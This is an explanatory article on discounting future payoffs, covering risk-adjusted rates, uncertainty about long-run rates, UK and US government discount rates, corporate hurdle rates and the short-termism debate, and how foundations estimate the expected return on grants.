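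This method shows how much an ordinary discount rate reduces payoffs for risk. If the risk-free rate is 4% and a company uses 8%, it implicitly multiplies each payoff by (1.04/1.08)^t to account for risk. It treats an expected $100m as equivalent to a guaranteed $96m on the same date if the payoff is one year away, $69m if it is ten years away and $47m if it is twenty. In the example above, the company would have valued the payoff at $46m instead of $54m, because the 8% rate adjusts for more risk than investors see in the payoff.

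A constant risk premium is right when the risk of a payoff builds up at a steady pace, as it roughly does for a hotel chain's income. Each year the economy may do better or worse than expected, and these surprises accumulate, so income in year ten is exposed to about ten times as many as income in year one. For an established business whose exposure to the economy stays roughly the same, an analyst can use one rate without much error.

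Using a single discount rate for every year is wrong when most of the risk comes early. Freeman and Groom describe private companies that build public facilities, such as hospitals, in return for regular government payments. The company usually bears the construction risk in the first few years, and after that its income is very safe. A rate high enough for the construction stage would undervalue the twenty years of government payments. One practical solution is to use a higher rate until the main uncertainty ends and a lower one afterwards.

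Certainty equivalents are harder to estimate than discount rates, which is probably why companies use them less. An oil company can take them from the market, because the price buyers agree to today for oil delivered next year already allows for risk. Most projects have no such market, so the analyst has to judge how much investors would give up for a guarantee.

The certainty equivalent is also separate from the chance of failure. In the project with a 50% risk of failure in year one, multiplying the promised payoff by 0.5 gives the expected payoff. If the risk of failure is unrelated to the wider economy, shareholders with many other investments don't need to reduce it further. But a founder with all their savings in the project would accept a guaranteed payment of much less than half the promised payoff instead.

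### When the right rate is uncertain

Nobody knows what return will be available elsewhere over the next century. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that analysts should account for this by averaging the payoff's present value under each possible rate. If an analyst thinks that 1% and 7% are equally likely, discounting at the average rate of 4% gives the wrong answer.

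The table does this for a $1,000 payoff, using continuous compounding, in which interest builds up at every moment instead of once a year.

| Years until payoff | Value today at 1% | Value today at 7% | Average | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 | $497 | $701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | $607 | $30 | $318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $368 | $0.91 | $184 | 1.7% |
| 500 | $6.74 | almost $0 | $3.37 | 1.1% |

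Over ten years, both possible rates, 1% and 7%, contribute to the average. Over a hundred years, the payoff is worth less than a dollar if the rate is 7%, so nearly all its expected value comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%. The effective rate therefore falls towards 1% as the horizon gets longer. If the analyst had used 4% throughout, the payoff in a hundred years would have been worth only $18, a tenth of the correct average.

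Gollier (2004), in *Maximizing the Expected Net Future Value as an Alternative Strategy to Gamma Discounting*, found that similar reasoning could lead to the opposite conclusion. The analyst can compare the payoff with what the project's cost would have grown to elsewhere, instead of discounting the payoff to today. In a hundred years, $1 grows to $2.72 at 1% and to $1,097 at 7%, an average of $550. To match this, a project would have to earn 6.3% a year, and over longer periods the required rate rises towards 7%.

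The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same project. If a project costs $1 and pays $20 in a hundred years, the payoff is worth $3.69 today under Weitzman's method, so the project looks well worth funding. Under Gollier's, it looks like a poor investment, because investing the $1 elsewhere would yield an average of $550 by the same date.

Gollier and Weitzman (2010) resolved the disagreement in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* Both calculations added up dollars from different possible futures without adjusting for how much a dollar would matter in each. If investments earn 7% for a century, people will be far richer than if they earn 1%, and an extra dollar will matter much less to them.

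Suppose that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich (μ = 1). In a simple model, people in the 7% future are about 403 times as rich as those in the 1% future. The $1 cost grows to $1,097 in the rich future, but that matters only as much as the $2.72 it grows to in the poor one. Measured in dollars in the poor future, the cost is therefore $2.72 in both futures, while the $20 payoff is worth $20 in the poor future and about 5 cents in the rich one, for an average of $10.02. Dividing $10.02 by $2.72 gives 3.69, the same figure as Weitzman's method.

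With other values of μ, the analyst has to adjust the weight of each future, but the two methods still agree and the rate still falls towards its lowest possible value. This decline depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If the rate were drawn again each year, with equal odds of 1% and 7%, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would be just under 4% at every horizon.

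How far long-run rates should decline is therefore partly an empirical matter. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. They estimated a substantial decline, of 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years, only when they allowed for the possibility that growth settles at a permanently different level.

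This issue is minor for most companies. At ten years, the effective rate in Weitzman's example is 3.6% instead of 4%, even though the possible rates range widely, from 1% to 7%. The issue matters much more for nuclear waste, flood defences or a foundation that hopes to affect the next century.

### The rates governments use

Government discount rates are usually real, meaning they apply to payoffs already adjusted for inflation. Companies usually use a nominal cost of capital, which includes expected inflation. A company's 8% and a government's 3% are therefore closer than they look. With inflation at 2.5%, a nominal 8% is about 5.4% in real terms.

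The UK has changed how it sets its discount rate several times. The Treasury set a real rate of 8% for nationalised industries in 1967, based on what private companies sought from low-risk projects, and raised it to 10% in 1969. In 2003, according to an HM Treasury policy paper, it stopped basing the rate on private-sector returns and adopted Ramsey's formula. It also introduced lower rates for benefits more than thirty years away.

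The 3.5% rate from 2003 lasted until autumn 2026. The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026), and on 28 October it updated the Green Book with a new headline rate of 3%. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and had agreed to review the rate every five years.

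| Years from now | UK rate before the change | Rate that Freeman and Groom recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% (now the headline rate) |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |

Each rate applies only to the years in its own row. On the recommended schedule, an analyst would discount a £1,000 benefit in year fifty at 3% for the first thirty years and 2.5% for the next twenty, making it worth £251 today, up from £197 on the old schedule. The change matters less over short periods, raising the present value of a benefit in year five by only about 2.5%.

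The recommended 3% consists of a risk-free rate of 2% and a premium of 1% for systematic risk. Freeman and Groom used Ramsey's formula to estimate a risk-free rate of 1.875%, after subtracting half a percentage point because the possibility of a severe economic disaster makes saving more valuable. Inflation-protected government bonds gave slightly over 2%. Freeman and Groom reject some economists' argument that a government can ignore risk because it spreads each project's cost over many taxpayers, presumably because spreading a loss widely helps little when a recession has already made most taxpayers poorer. Their estimates of the premium ranged from 0.5% using a model of social welfare to 1.9% using market returns.

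For effects more than 125 years away, they recommend abandoning standard discount rates and describing directly how a project would affect people's welfare. A benefit 200 years away is worth about seven times as much today at a 1% discount rate as at 2%, and no evidence can settle the rate that precisely.

The lower rate does not give departments more money, although the government presented it as a way to boost investment. The annexes by Freeman and Groom call the change a "zero sum game", because ministers set most budgets before officials compare individual projects. A lower rate helps projects with distant benefits, which then displace projects with earlier benefits.

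US policy has moved in the other direction. In 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the two discount rates that agencies had used to assess regulations, 7% and 3%, with a single real rate of 2%. OMB (2023) based this on thirty years of inflation-adjusted returns on government bonds, which averaged 1.7%, and added 0.3 percentage points to match a different measure of inflation. For effects after 2079, the rate gradually fell to 1.1%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

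The 2023 guidance for regulations lasted little more than a year. The administration rescinded it in January 2025, according to Cordes (2026), one of its peer reviewers. *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that campaigns for public access to environmental data, explains that the order restored the 2003 guidance and its rates of 7% and 3%. OMB's reinstated 1992 circular also sets a real rate of 7% for public investment.

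OMB publishes much lower rates each year for narrower purposes, such as deciding whether an agency should lease or buy a building. For 2026, the nominal rates range from 3.4% over three years to 4.1% over thirty (OMB, 2026). Under OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026), agencies may not use these rates to assess regulations or to weigh the costs and benefits of public investment.

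The 7% rate approximates the average pre-tax return on private investment. The argument for using it is that a public project may take money from private investment, so the project should earn at least as much. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* argued against basing the British rate on opportunity cost in this way.

Even if opportunity cost is the right basis, 7% looks too high for a typical public project, because the average private investment carries more systematic risk. A public project should have to match the return on investments as risky as itself. Freeman and Groom's estimates for Britain from market returns alone, a 2% risk-free rate and a 1.9% risk premium, add up to about 4%. The choice of rate can easily decide whether a project goes ahead. A payoff of $1,000 in thirty years is worth $412 today at 3%, $308 at 4% and $131 at 7%, so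 a project that costs $300 today is worth doing at 3% or 4% but not at 7%.

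## What companies do: hurdle rates and the dispute over short-termism

The textbook rule is that a company should approve any project whose expected return exceeds its cost of capital. Most large companies require a return several percentage points above their cost of capital, and they rarely change the requirement when that cost changes. Economists disagree about whether this shows that managers neglect distant payoffs, because caution about risk can lead to the same decisions.

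### Hurdle rates and the cost of capital

Managers of listed companies sometimes mention the return they require on investments during regular calls with analysts and investors. In early 2014, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9–9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%. For *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025), Gormsen and Huber collected such statements from calls between 2002 and 2021. They and their research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs and recorded 2,728 hurdle rates from 1,284 companies, most of them large. Managers have some reason to be accurate, since analysts can compare the figures with later results and lawyers can use them in lawsuits.

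The average hurdle rate was 15.7%, compared with an average cost of capital of 8.4% by the companies' own estimates. More than half of this gap seems to come from accounting. Many companies leave some head-office costs out of a project's forecast and demand a higher return to cover them. Gormsen and Huber could confirm that the company had included all its overheads for only 15% of the hurdle rates, and those averaged 11.5%. The remaining gap of about three percentage points lowers the value of a payoff in two years by about 5% and of one in twenty years by 43%.

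Hurdle rates also adjust slowly to changes in the cost of capital. When a company's cost of capital changes by one percentage point, its hurdle rate hardly moves within two years. It moves by about 0.25 points over three to four years, and by about 0.6 over twelve years or more. Suppose a company's hurdle rate is 12% and its cost of capital falls from 9% to 7%. Three or four years later, the hurdle rate would typically be 11.5%. The company would still reject a project that earns 11%, although the project now beats the cost of capital by four points instead of two.

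Managers usually know that their cost of capital has changed. About 70% of companies gave a different estimate of it within two years, but only 17% gave a different hurdle rate. In *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, a summary of their research, Gormsen and Huber (2025) report that the average gap between the two rates at American companies grew from three percentage points in 2002 to five in 2020. They attribute more than half of the increase to companies adjusting their hurdle rates slowly as the cost of capital fell.

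These rates appear to affect how much companies invest. When a company's hurdle rate rises by one point, its net investment over the next year is lower by about 0.8% of its capital, or $8m for a company with $1bn of capital. Economists had wondered why American companies invested so little after 2002 even though investors valued them highly. By 2019 the cumulative shortfall exceeded 20% of the capital stock, and Gormsen and Huber calculate that the wider gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital is large enough to account for most of it. This evidence is a correlation. A company that becomes more pessimistic about its prospects might both raise its hurdle rate and invest less. The result holds after controlling for analysts' cash flow forecasts, which makes pessimism a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

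### Why companies keep hurdle rates high

In slides on *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber report that 59% of managers believe the gap adds value. One argument is that a high, stable hurdle rate stops managers from expanding their departments for the sake of it. Another is that it roughly accounts for the value of being able to wait. In Dixit and Pindyck's widget example, waiting was the better choice, and a high enough hurdle rate would have led the company to wait.

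A company may also have more good projects than people to run them. The opportunity cost of a project is then the return on the next-best project the same people could run, which may be much higher than the cost of capital. Graham (2022) reports in *Presidential Address* that only one in five companies accept every project that clears their hurdle rate. But if managers' time is scarce, the company should charge each project for the time it uses, because a higher discount rate penalises projects that pay late, even if they need little supervision.

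Some companies value a hurdle rate that never changes. An executive told Graham that this made the rate "sacred" and gave mid-level employees a clear benchmark. The chief financial officer (CFO) of another company said it had used 17% for decades before cutting the rate by four percentage points in 2015. A fixed rate simplifies internal arguments, but it leads the company to reject projects it should accept whenever capital becomes cheaper.

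Competition seems to limit how far companies can set their hurdle rates above their cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber found that companies with more market power had substantially widened this gap since 2002, while those with little had not. Their explanation is that a company facing strong rivals cannot earn returns far above its cost of capital for long, so rejecting all projects with lower returns is expensive. A company with loyal customers and few competitors can turn down good projects for years and remain very profitable.

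### Payback periods and adjustments for risk

Graham's main evidence comes from surveys of CFOs in March 2019 and March 2020. Among companies with more than $1bn in revenue, 77% always or almost always used NPV to choose projects. Only 40% of smaller companies did, and payback was far more common among them. Written comments from the smaller companies suggest that they lacked money, time or financial expertise. Using payback is not always a mistake, because how soon a project returns its cash can matter to a small company that cannot borrow, for the same reason it mattered to Fisher's landowner.

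Limited foresight may also shorten horizons. In a 2018 survey, CFOs considered their plans reliable for only about two years ahead, down from about three years in 2013. Over the same period, the expected life of new projects fell by one or two years. Graham suggests that the difficulty of forecasting, and not only pressure from investors, causes this form of short-termism. CFOs gave the 2013 figures from memory in 2018, so the decline is less certain than the short horizon itself. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a trade body, similarly reported in its *Survey* (2020) that finance teams were analysing cash flows over shorter periods because product lifecycles had become more volatile.

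In a more recent AFP survey of 295 practitioners, conducted in October 2025, 62% of organisations used their calculated cost of capital as the standard hurdle rate and 38% set a higher one (AFP, 2026). This suggests a smaller problem than the earnings calls do, but the samples differ, and the survey results give the share of organisations that set a higher rate, not how much higher it was.

AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026) reports from the same survey that 63% of organisations allow for risk by testing pessimistic scenarios, 52% by building financial cushions into their projections and 48% by raising the hurdle rate. These figures add up to 163%, so at least three in ten organisations use more than one method. Testing a pessimistic scenario does no harm by itself, but a company that lowers its cash-flow forecast for a risk and then raises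 the hurdle rate for the same risk counts it twice.

Suppose a project has an 80% chance of paying $100m in five years and the cost of capital is 8%. The expected payoff is $80m, which is worth $54m today. The $80m already accounts for the chance of failure, so a manager who also raises the rate to 12% "for risk" counts that chance twice and values the project at $45m, which is 17% too low. If the payoff were ten years away, the error would be 30%. This double-counting could make a company look short-sighted even if nobody in it prefers early payoffs.

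### Evidence that managers sacrifice later value

High hurdle rates could have many causes, so a better test of short-termism would keep the project the same and change only the pressure to show results soon. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) did this in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, a survey that asked 401 financial executives about a hypothetical company. Near the end of a quarter, the company, which has a 12% cost of capital, finds a project that would earn 16% at the same risk as the rest of the firm. Analysts expect the company to earn $1.90 a share this quarter, and starting the project would reduce the quarter's earnings by ten cents a share.

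| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally valuable in every row. Some executives may have had a hurdle rate above 16%, which would help explain why the first figure is 80% instead of 100%. But higher hurdle rates can't explain the drop to 59% when the project would make the company miss the analysts' forecast. Executives gave similar answers about their own companies. If earnings looked likely to fall short, 80% would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that meant losing a little value. 78% would give up some value to make earnings smoother.

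This is strong evidence that reported earnings influence investment, but weaker evidence that the stock market is to blame. Executives at private companies, which have no share price to protect, gave the project a 63% chance in the second row, compared with 59% at public companies. The sample included only 46 private companies, though, and some may have hoped to go public or had lenders who watched their earnings. The chance also stayed near 50% when the company would miss the forecast by 50 cents anyway, so many executives seem to dislike lower earnings even when they can't reach a target. The executives described most of the sacrifices only as small or moderate, so the survey doesn't show how much value companies lose.

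Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked at which cancer drug trials companies actually ran. A company usually has to show that a new cancer drug extends patients' lives, which takes longer if the patients would have lived for years without it. One trial for prostate cancer that had spread took three years, while one for early-stage prostate cancer took eighteen. If companies avoid slow projects, we would expect them to run fewer trials for early cancers.

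Between 1973 and 2011, there were nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to other organs, about 10% of whom survive for five years. There were about 6,000 trials for patients with localised cancers, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. This pattern alone doesn't show that companies are short-sighted, because early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, and anyone would prefer a quick result to a slow one.

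Budish and colleagues addressed the first problem by looking at cancers for which regulators accept evidence other than survival, so trials can be short even if patients live a long time. For those cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials, which suggests that a lack of scientific opportunity was not the main reason for the pattern. To address the second problem, they compared companies with public funders. Both ran fewer trials when patients lived longer, but the tendency was significantly stronger for companies. Public funders deliberately pay for research that companies avoid, which may explain part of the difference.

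They estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delay in bringing drugs to market. This includes the effect of delays that even a funder willing to wait would respond to, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of short-termism.

### Patents or impatience?

Companies might avoid long trials because they discount the future too heavily, or because the patent will expire soon after the drug goes on sale. American patents generally last 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for them before testing the drug in patients, so a longer trial leaves fewer years to sell without competition. Discounting reduces the weight the company gives to each of those years. Budish and colleagues include both effects in their model.

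A simplified example shows how the two differ. Suppose a company obtains a 20-year patent on a drug when its trial begins. The drug then earns $100m a year until the patent expires and nothing afterwards. The table gives the present value of those earnings, ignoring costs and the chance of failure.

| Protection and discount rate | Three-year trial | Eighteen-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 17 years of protected sales for either drug, at 8% | $724m | $228m |
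| Patent expires 20 years after the trial begins, at 8% | $724m | $45m |
| Patent expires 20 years after the trial begins, at 12% | $507m | $22m |

If 8% is the right rate, the difference between $724m and $228m is the ordinary cost of waiting. The fall from $228m to $45m comes from the patent, which leaves only two years of protected sales after an eighteen-year trial. Discounting at 12% then halves what remains. A company that refuses to pay $100m for this trial is not being short-sighted, because at 8% the earnings are worth only $45m to it. Patients lose out because the patent rule gives the company too little of the benefit.

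These effects can be separated in the model but not in the trial data, and Budish and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show which is more important. This matters for policy because starting the patent when the drug goes on sale would restore the lost patent time but wouldn't correct excessive discounting. With 17 years of protected sales, a company that discounted at 12% would still value the earnings from the eighteen-year trial at $93m instead of $228m. If a country introduced such a patent and companies still avoided long trials that were profitable at their true cost of capital, excessive discounting would be a more likely cause.

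### High profits and patient investors

The main case against widespread short-termism is that its predicted consequences have not appeared. Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, made this argument in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018). Critics had warned since around 1980 that American companies were sacrificing their long-term prospects. If they were right, profits should have suffered by then, but they were near record highs. Kaplan also pointed to venture capital funds, which invest in young companies that may lose money for years. If established companies were leaving many good long-term projects undone, these funds should have been able to earn exceptional returns by financing them.

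Share prices also show that investors care about distant earnings. Suppose a company's dividends grow by 4% a year forever and shareholders require an annual return of 8.4%, close to the American average. Its shares are worth about 23 times next year's dividend, and two-thirds of that value comes from dividends more than ten years away. Investors who ignored those later dividends would pay less than eight times next year's dividend. The stock market trades at a much higher multiple. Investors have also paid high prices for companies such as Amazon while their profits were small, and technology companies are now spending heavily on AI data centres that may take years to pay off.

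Harvard law professor Mark Roe argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that critics blame the stock market for problems with other causes. American companies' spending on research has grown, and investment has also been weak in countries where shareholders put less pressure on managers. On the other side, Budish and colleagues cite research by Shai Bernstein that found lower-quality innovation at public companies than at private ones, though Bernstein did not directly measure how long projects took to reach the market.

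High profits are good evidence against the claim that short-termism is ruining American companies, but they don't show that companies invest enough. Suppose a company with an 8% cost of capital has two $100m projects, one earning 20% a year and the other 10%. If it accepts both, it earns $30m on $200m, a return of 15%. If its hurdle rate is 12%, it accepts only the first and reports a return of 20%, but its shareholders forgo the $2m a year that the second project would have earned above its cost of capital.

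High share prices are ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. They show that investors value distant profits, so it is hard to blame underinvestment on general impatience among shareholders. But Gormsen and Huber began with the puzzle that companies invested too little given those prices. Investors can be patient while managers worry about the next earnings report or keep using an old hurdle rate. The evidence that some companies underinvest is clearer than the evidence that the stock market ignores the long term.

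### Fear of a single failure

Managers may also reject long-term projects because they are risky. In *Utility Theory* (Harvard Business Review, 1966), Ralph Swalm reported measurements of how executives weighed possible gains against losses. Many turned down gambles that their company could easily have afforded. Swalm concluded that their attitude to risk depended more on the sums they were used to handling than on the company's finances. Lovallo, Koller, Uhlaner and Kahneman made a similar argument in *Your Company Is Too Risk-Averse* (2020), and recommended that companies assess projects as a portfolio instead of one at a time.

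Suppose a project costs $10m and has a 40% chance of returning $40m. The expected payoff is $16m, so on average the company gains $6m. But the manager has a 60% chance of losing the whole $10m, and may lose a promotion as well. If the company runs twenty such projects and their results are independent, it expects to gain $120m. It has about a 5% chance of losing money, which happens only if fewer than five projects succeed. The company would therefore be wrong to reject the project, even if the manager is right that it will probably fail.

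The company's incentives often encourage this caution. Graham finds evidence that managers' careers suffer more from bad results than they benefit from equally good ones. Spreading risk across twenty projects also helps less if they all depend on the same technology or economic conditions, because they could fail together. The company would then have good reason to be more careful.

This aversion to risk can look like short-termism because ambitious projects tend to be both slow and likely to fail. When a company rejects a drug that has a small chance of success and would take twelve years to develop, an outsider can't tell whether the risk or the delay put the managers off. Managers who respond to risk by raising the discount rate make the two motives even harder to separate. To distinguish them, researchers need projects in which risk and delay do not go together.

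| A project with a positive NPV | Manager who neglects distant payoffs | Manager who fears a single failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pays within a year but will probably fail | Accepts | Rejects |
| Almost certain to pay, but in fifteen years | Rejects | Accepts |
| Pays in fifteen years and will probably fail | Rejects | Rejects |

Existing studies only partly provide this test. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, the project had the same risk in every scenario, so fear of its failure cannot explain why executives were less willing to approve it when it would make them miss the forecast. This suggests that they felt pressure over short-term earnings. The cancer data are less clear, because a longer trial also leaves more time for a rival drug or a change in medical practice to make the results worthless.

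Hurdle rates provide some evidence that companies are too cautious. Gormsen and Huber found that hurdle rates exceed the cost of capital by more at companies with more company-specific risk, which shareholders with many investments can largely ignore. Risk-averse managers would produce this pattern, but so would managers who sensibly use the option to wait, which can be worth more when a project's value is uncertain.

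A company could learn more about why its managers avoid some projects by, for example, funding projects in groups of twenty and judging managers on the results of the whole group. If fear of a single failure had been the problem, managers should then propose more risky projects, including ones that pay off quickly. If they still avoided safe projects with distant payoffs, the company would have better evidence of short-termism, and could try basing more of managers' pay on results several years later.

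## Estimating expected return when the payoff is social good

A company can eventually check its forecasts against the money it receives. The benefits of a foundation's grants go to other people, so the foundation has to decide for itself how much those benefits are worth. It must also estimate how much of the benefit would have happened without its money.

Foundations began borrowing methods from investors in the late 1990s. HistPhil (2020) mentions a 1997 Harvard Business Review article that urged them to learn from venture capital, and REDF, a San Francisco fund that tried to put a money value on its work with homeless people. The Hewlett Foundation's *Making Every Dollar Count* (2008) described a formula that the foundation, a large Californian funder, had piloted the year before:

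Expected return = (benefit × likelihood of success × contribution) / cost

### The four terms

The benefit is what the work would achieve if everything went to plan, and the likelihood is the chance that it does. The contribution is the share of the result that the funder is responsible for. The cost includes the grant, staff time and overheads.

Paul Brest, then Hewlett's president, and two co-authors explained the method in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Their example was a plan to spend $30m over eight years on reducing corruption in Nigeria through work such as tracking public spending. Research suggested that such work, by Hewlett and others, could double the incomes of about 8 million people living on less than $2 a day. After consulting outside experts, staff estimated a 25% chance of success. Hewlett would provide less than 5% of the money, but staff put its contribution at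 10% because they expected its influence to exceed its share of the funding.

Multiplying these gives 200,000 people with doubled incomes, or about 6,700 for every $1m spent. If each person earns an extra $644 a year for ten years, the return is about $43 per dollar. *Profiles of Eight Integrated Cost Approaches to Measuring and/or Estimating Social Value* (Tuan, 2008) reports that Hewlett did not discount these benefits, because the projects it was comparing had similar horizons and there was little agreement on the right rate. Leaving out the discount is reasonable for ranking those projects, but not for comparing them with one whose benefits come decades later.

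Hewlett's staff based the likelihood of success on whether the strategy was right, whether the grantees could carry it out and whether outside conditions would allow it. These chances multiply, as in a decision tree, so three independent chances of 63% would give the overall 25%.

A funder also has to decide whose benefits to count. REDF at first counted only what the government gained when someone found work, through higher tax revenue and lower welfare payments. The Robin Hood Foundation, which fights poverty in New York, counts the gains to poor people and their families. The two could value the same training course very differently even if they agreed on the facts.

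### A job-training grant that returns $23 per dollar

Robin Hood illustrates its method with a fictional course, based on its real grants, that trains women for construction work. Of the 150 women who enrol, 41 keep a job for between three and twelve months and 31 keep one for more than a year. The first group gains about $120,000 in total. Each woman in the second group earns an extra $12,000 a year, and Robin Hood assumes this gain lasts for 30 years and grows by 1.5% a year after inflation. It also counts higher future earnings for their children. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the benefits to both groups are worth $9.2m.

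Robin Hood uses a likelihood of 1, because the results already include the women who dropped out or lost their jobs. It puts its own contribution at 0.5. With a grant of $200,000, the return is $9.2m × 0.5 / $200,000 = $23 per dollar.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. It assumes that the children's gains rise and fall with their mothers' earnings.

| Assumption | Return per dollar |
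|---|---|
| Robin Hood's original assumptions | $23.00 |
| Children gain nothing | $20.50 |
| Discount rate is 7% instead of 3.5% | $15.10 |
| Half the gains would have happened without the course | $11.50 |
| Higher earnings last 10 years instead of 30 | $9.40 |
| Robin Hood's contribution is 0.1 instead of 0.5 | $4.60 |
| The last three changes together | $0.94 |

Doubling the discount rate reduces the return by about a third. The assumptions about what would have happened anyway matter more and are harder to check. The example compares each woman's earnings before and after the course, so it counts earnings from any job she would have found anyway as a benefit of the course. Robin Hood's *Measuring Success* (2019) lists such "counterfactual successes" among the flaws in crude measures of a training programme. A comparison with similar women who did not take the course would give a better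 estimate.

Robin Hood needs the ratios mainly to compare grants. It estimated a return of $12 per dollar for a health clinic and $1.90 for a programme that helps people manage their money. If these estimates and the one for job training are all too high by the same factor, the ranking is still right. But if half of the trainees' gains would have happened anyway and the clinic's estimate is accurate, the clinic has a slightly higher return than the job training.

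### How much credit a funder should take

The contribution term should measure the funder's counterfactual contribution, which is the share of the outcome that would not have happened without the funder. Robin Hood paid $200,000 of the course's $350,000 budget, or 57%. Staff lowered this to 50% because other donors could have replaced some of Robin Hood's money. For Nigeria, Hewlett set its contribution at double its share of the funding to allow for its influence. Either adjustment could be right, but Tuan describes both as subjective, and a funder that wants to approve a grant has a reason to prefer the higher number.

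Funders can also count the same benefit more than once. Suppose a project needs $3m and will produce $2m of benefits, and three funders consider giving $1m each. The project would fail if any one of them declined, so each credits itself with the full $2m and expects a return of $2 per dollar. Together they would spend $3m to produce $2m of benefits. If they split the credit in proportion to what each gave, each would expect 67 cents per dollar, and they would rightly reject the project.

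However, dividing credit in proportion to cost understates the value of the third funder's grant if the other two have already spent their money. The third funder should then pay, because the full $2m of benefits depends on its $1m. The method overstates the grant's value if a fourth donor would step in, because the grant then adds little to this project. Cost shares are useful for adding up the results of many funders, but a funder deciding on a grant needs to know how the others will respond.

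### What became of the two methods

The Hewlett Foundation extended its method to its population and environment programmes. According to its *Doing good today and better tomorrow* (2009), staff often found it difficult to produce credible and fully comparable estimates. For conservation in western North America, they interviewed experts individually and in groups, then adjusted the results using their own judgement.

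By 2012, expected return was one of ten elements in the Hewlett Foundation's planning process. The foundation's *Outcome Focused Grantmaking* (2012) explains that the board chose among broad goals without a cost-benefit analysis, and staff then used expected return to compare ways of reaching them. The education programme, for example, chose to promote critical thinking and related skills in American schools and community colleges because it estimated that this would have a higher return than universal pre-kindergarten or adult education.

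Larry Kramer replaced Brest as president of the Hewlett Foundation in 2012. The Hudson Institute's *Hewlett Foundation Should Be More Open About Shuttered Program* criticizes the foundation for dropping a "high-risk, high-reward" initiative in 2014 because of the same data that had seemed consistent with continuing it in 2010, and attributes the decision to the change of president.

Robin Hood's board saw a ratio for every proposed grant. Michael Weinstein, who wrote the charity's guide to the method, told HuffPost that the charity made no decision "solely on the basis of arithmetic". A former insider writes in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trust-Based Philanthropy Isn't an Excuse to Ignore Metrics* that metrics like these informed most funding decisions, and that the charity's hedge-fund donors were especially keen on them. The article defends measurement as many funders have turned to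 "trust-based" philanthropy, which gives grantees more freedom and requires fewer reports.

### Why a grant that will probably fail can be the best one

Robin Hood could estimate the return on job training because many people had already taken similar courses. Research and political campaigns rarely have such a record, and most of them may achieve little. In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky, one of the leaders of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that it should support some of them anyway, including work "more than 90% likely to fail". He called this hits-based giving.

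Karnofsky compared a $1m grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so Karnofsky considered them equally good. If the second grant could prevent 10,000 deaths, it would be twice as good as the first, although it would still fail nine times out of ten.

Karnofsky suspected that the returns to philanthropy are heavy-tailed, with a few enormous successes accounting for much of the total. If so, a funder can lose more by rejecting one great project than by funding several failures. He therefore argued against requiring strong evidence, expert agreement or a high chance of success, since doing so could exclude the biggest successes. The funder would instead look for important problems that others neglect, and rely on staff who know the subject well.

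Heavy-tailed returns also mean that a funder needs to make many grants. Suppose each $1m grant has a 5% chance of preventing 20,000 deaths, or 1,000 on average. Ten such grants, with independent results, would prevent 10,000 deaths on average, twice as many as ten grants that each prevent 500 for certain. But there is a 60% chance that they would prevent none. With sixty grants, that chance falls to about 5%.

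The same funder would learn little from its first ten results. If the true chance of success were 1% instead of 5%, each grant would prevent only 200 deaths on average, which is worse than a safe grant. But the chance of ten failures in a row would be 90% at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one, so such a run is weak evidence that the strategy is wrong. A funder could continue with a bad strategy for years before noticing.

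Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the funder's current statement, keeps the example of the 500 deaths but is more cautious. It warns that the funder's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants. It also mentions a funding bar, the minimum expected return a grant must reach.

### How many hits are on record

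Karnofsky gave three historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, which some credit with saving more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, an American heiress, funded early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors supported a movement that changed the American legal profession. Karnofsky included this last example for the size of its effect, whether or not it was good. The current statement leaves out the legal movement and adds the March of Dimes, a charity that funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine.

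Coefficient Giving also describes three successes of its own. Starting in 2017, it funded David Baker's work on designing proteins with AI, seven years before Baker shared a Nobel Prize. It was the first major funder of the "Yes in my backyard" movement for more housing, and it supported campaigns that persuaded over 2,700 companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Its listed disappointments include genetic technology against malaria-carrying mosquitoes, which has not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness, most of which did not lead to the proposed government funding.

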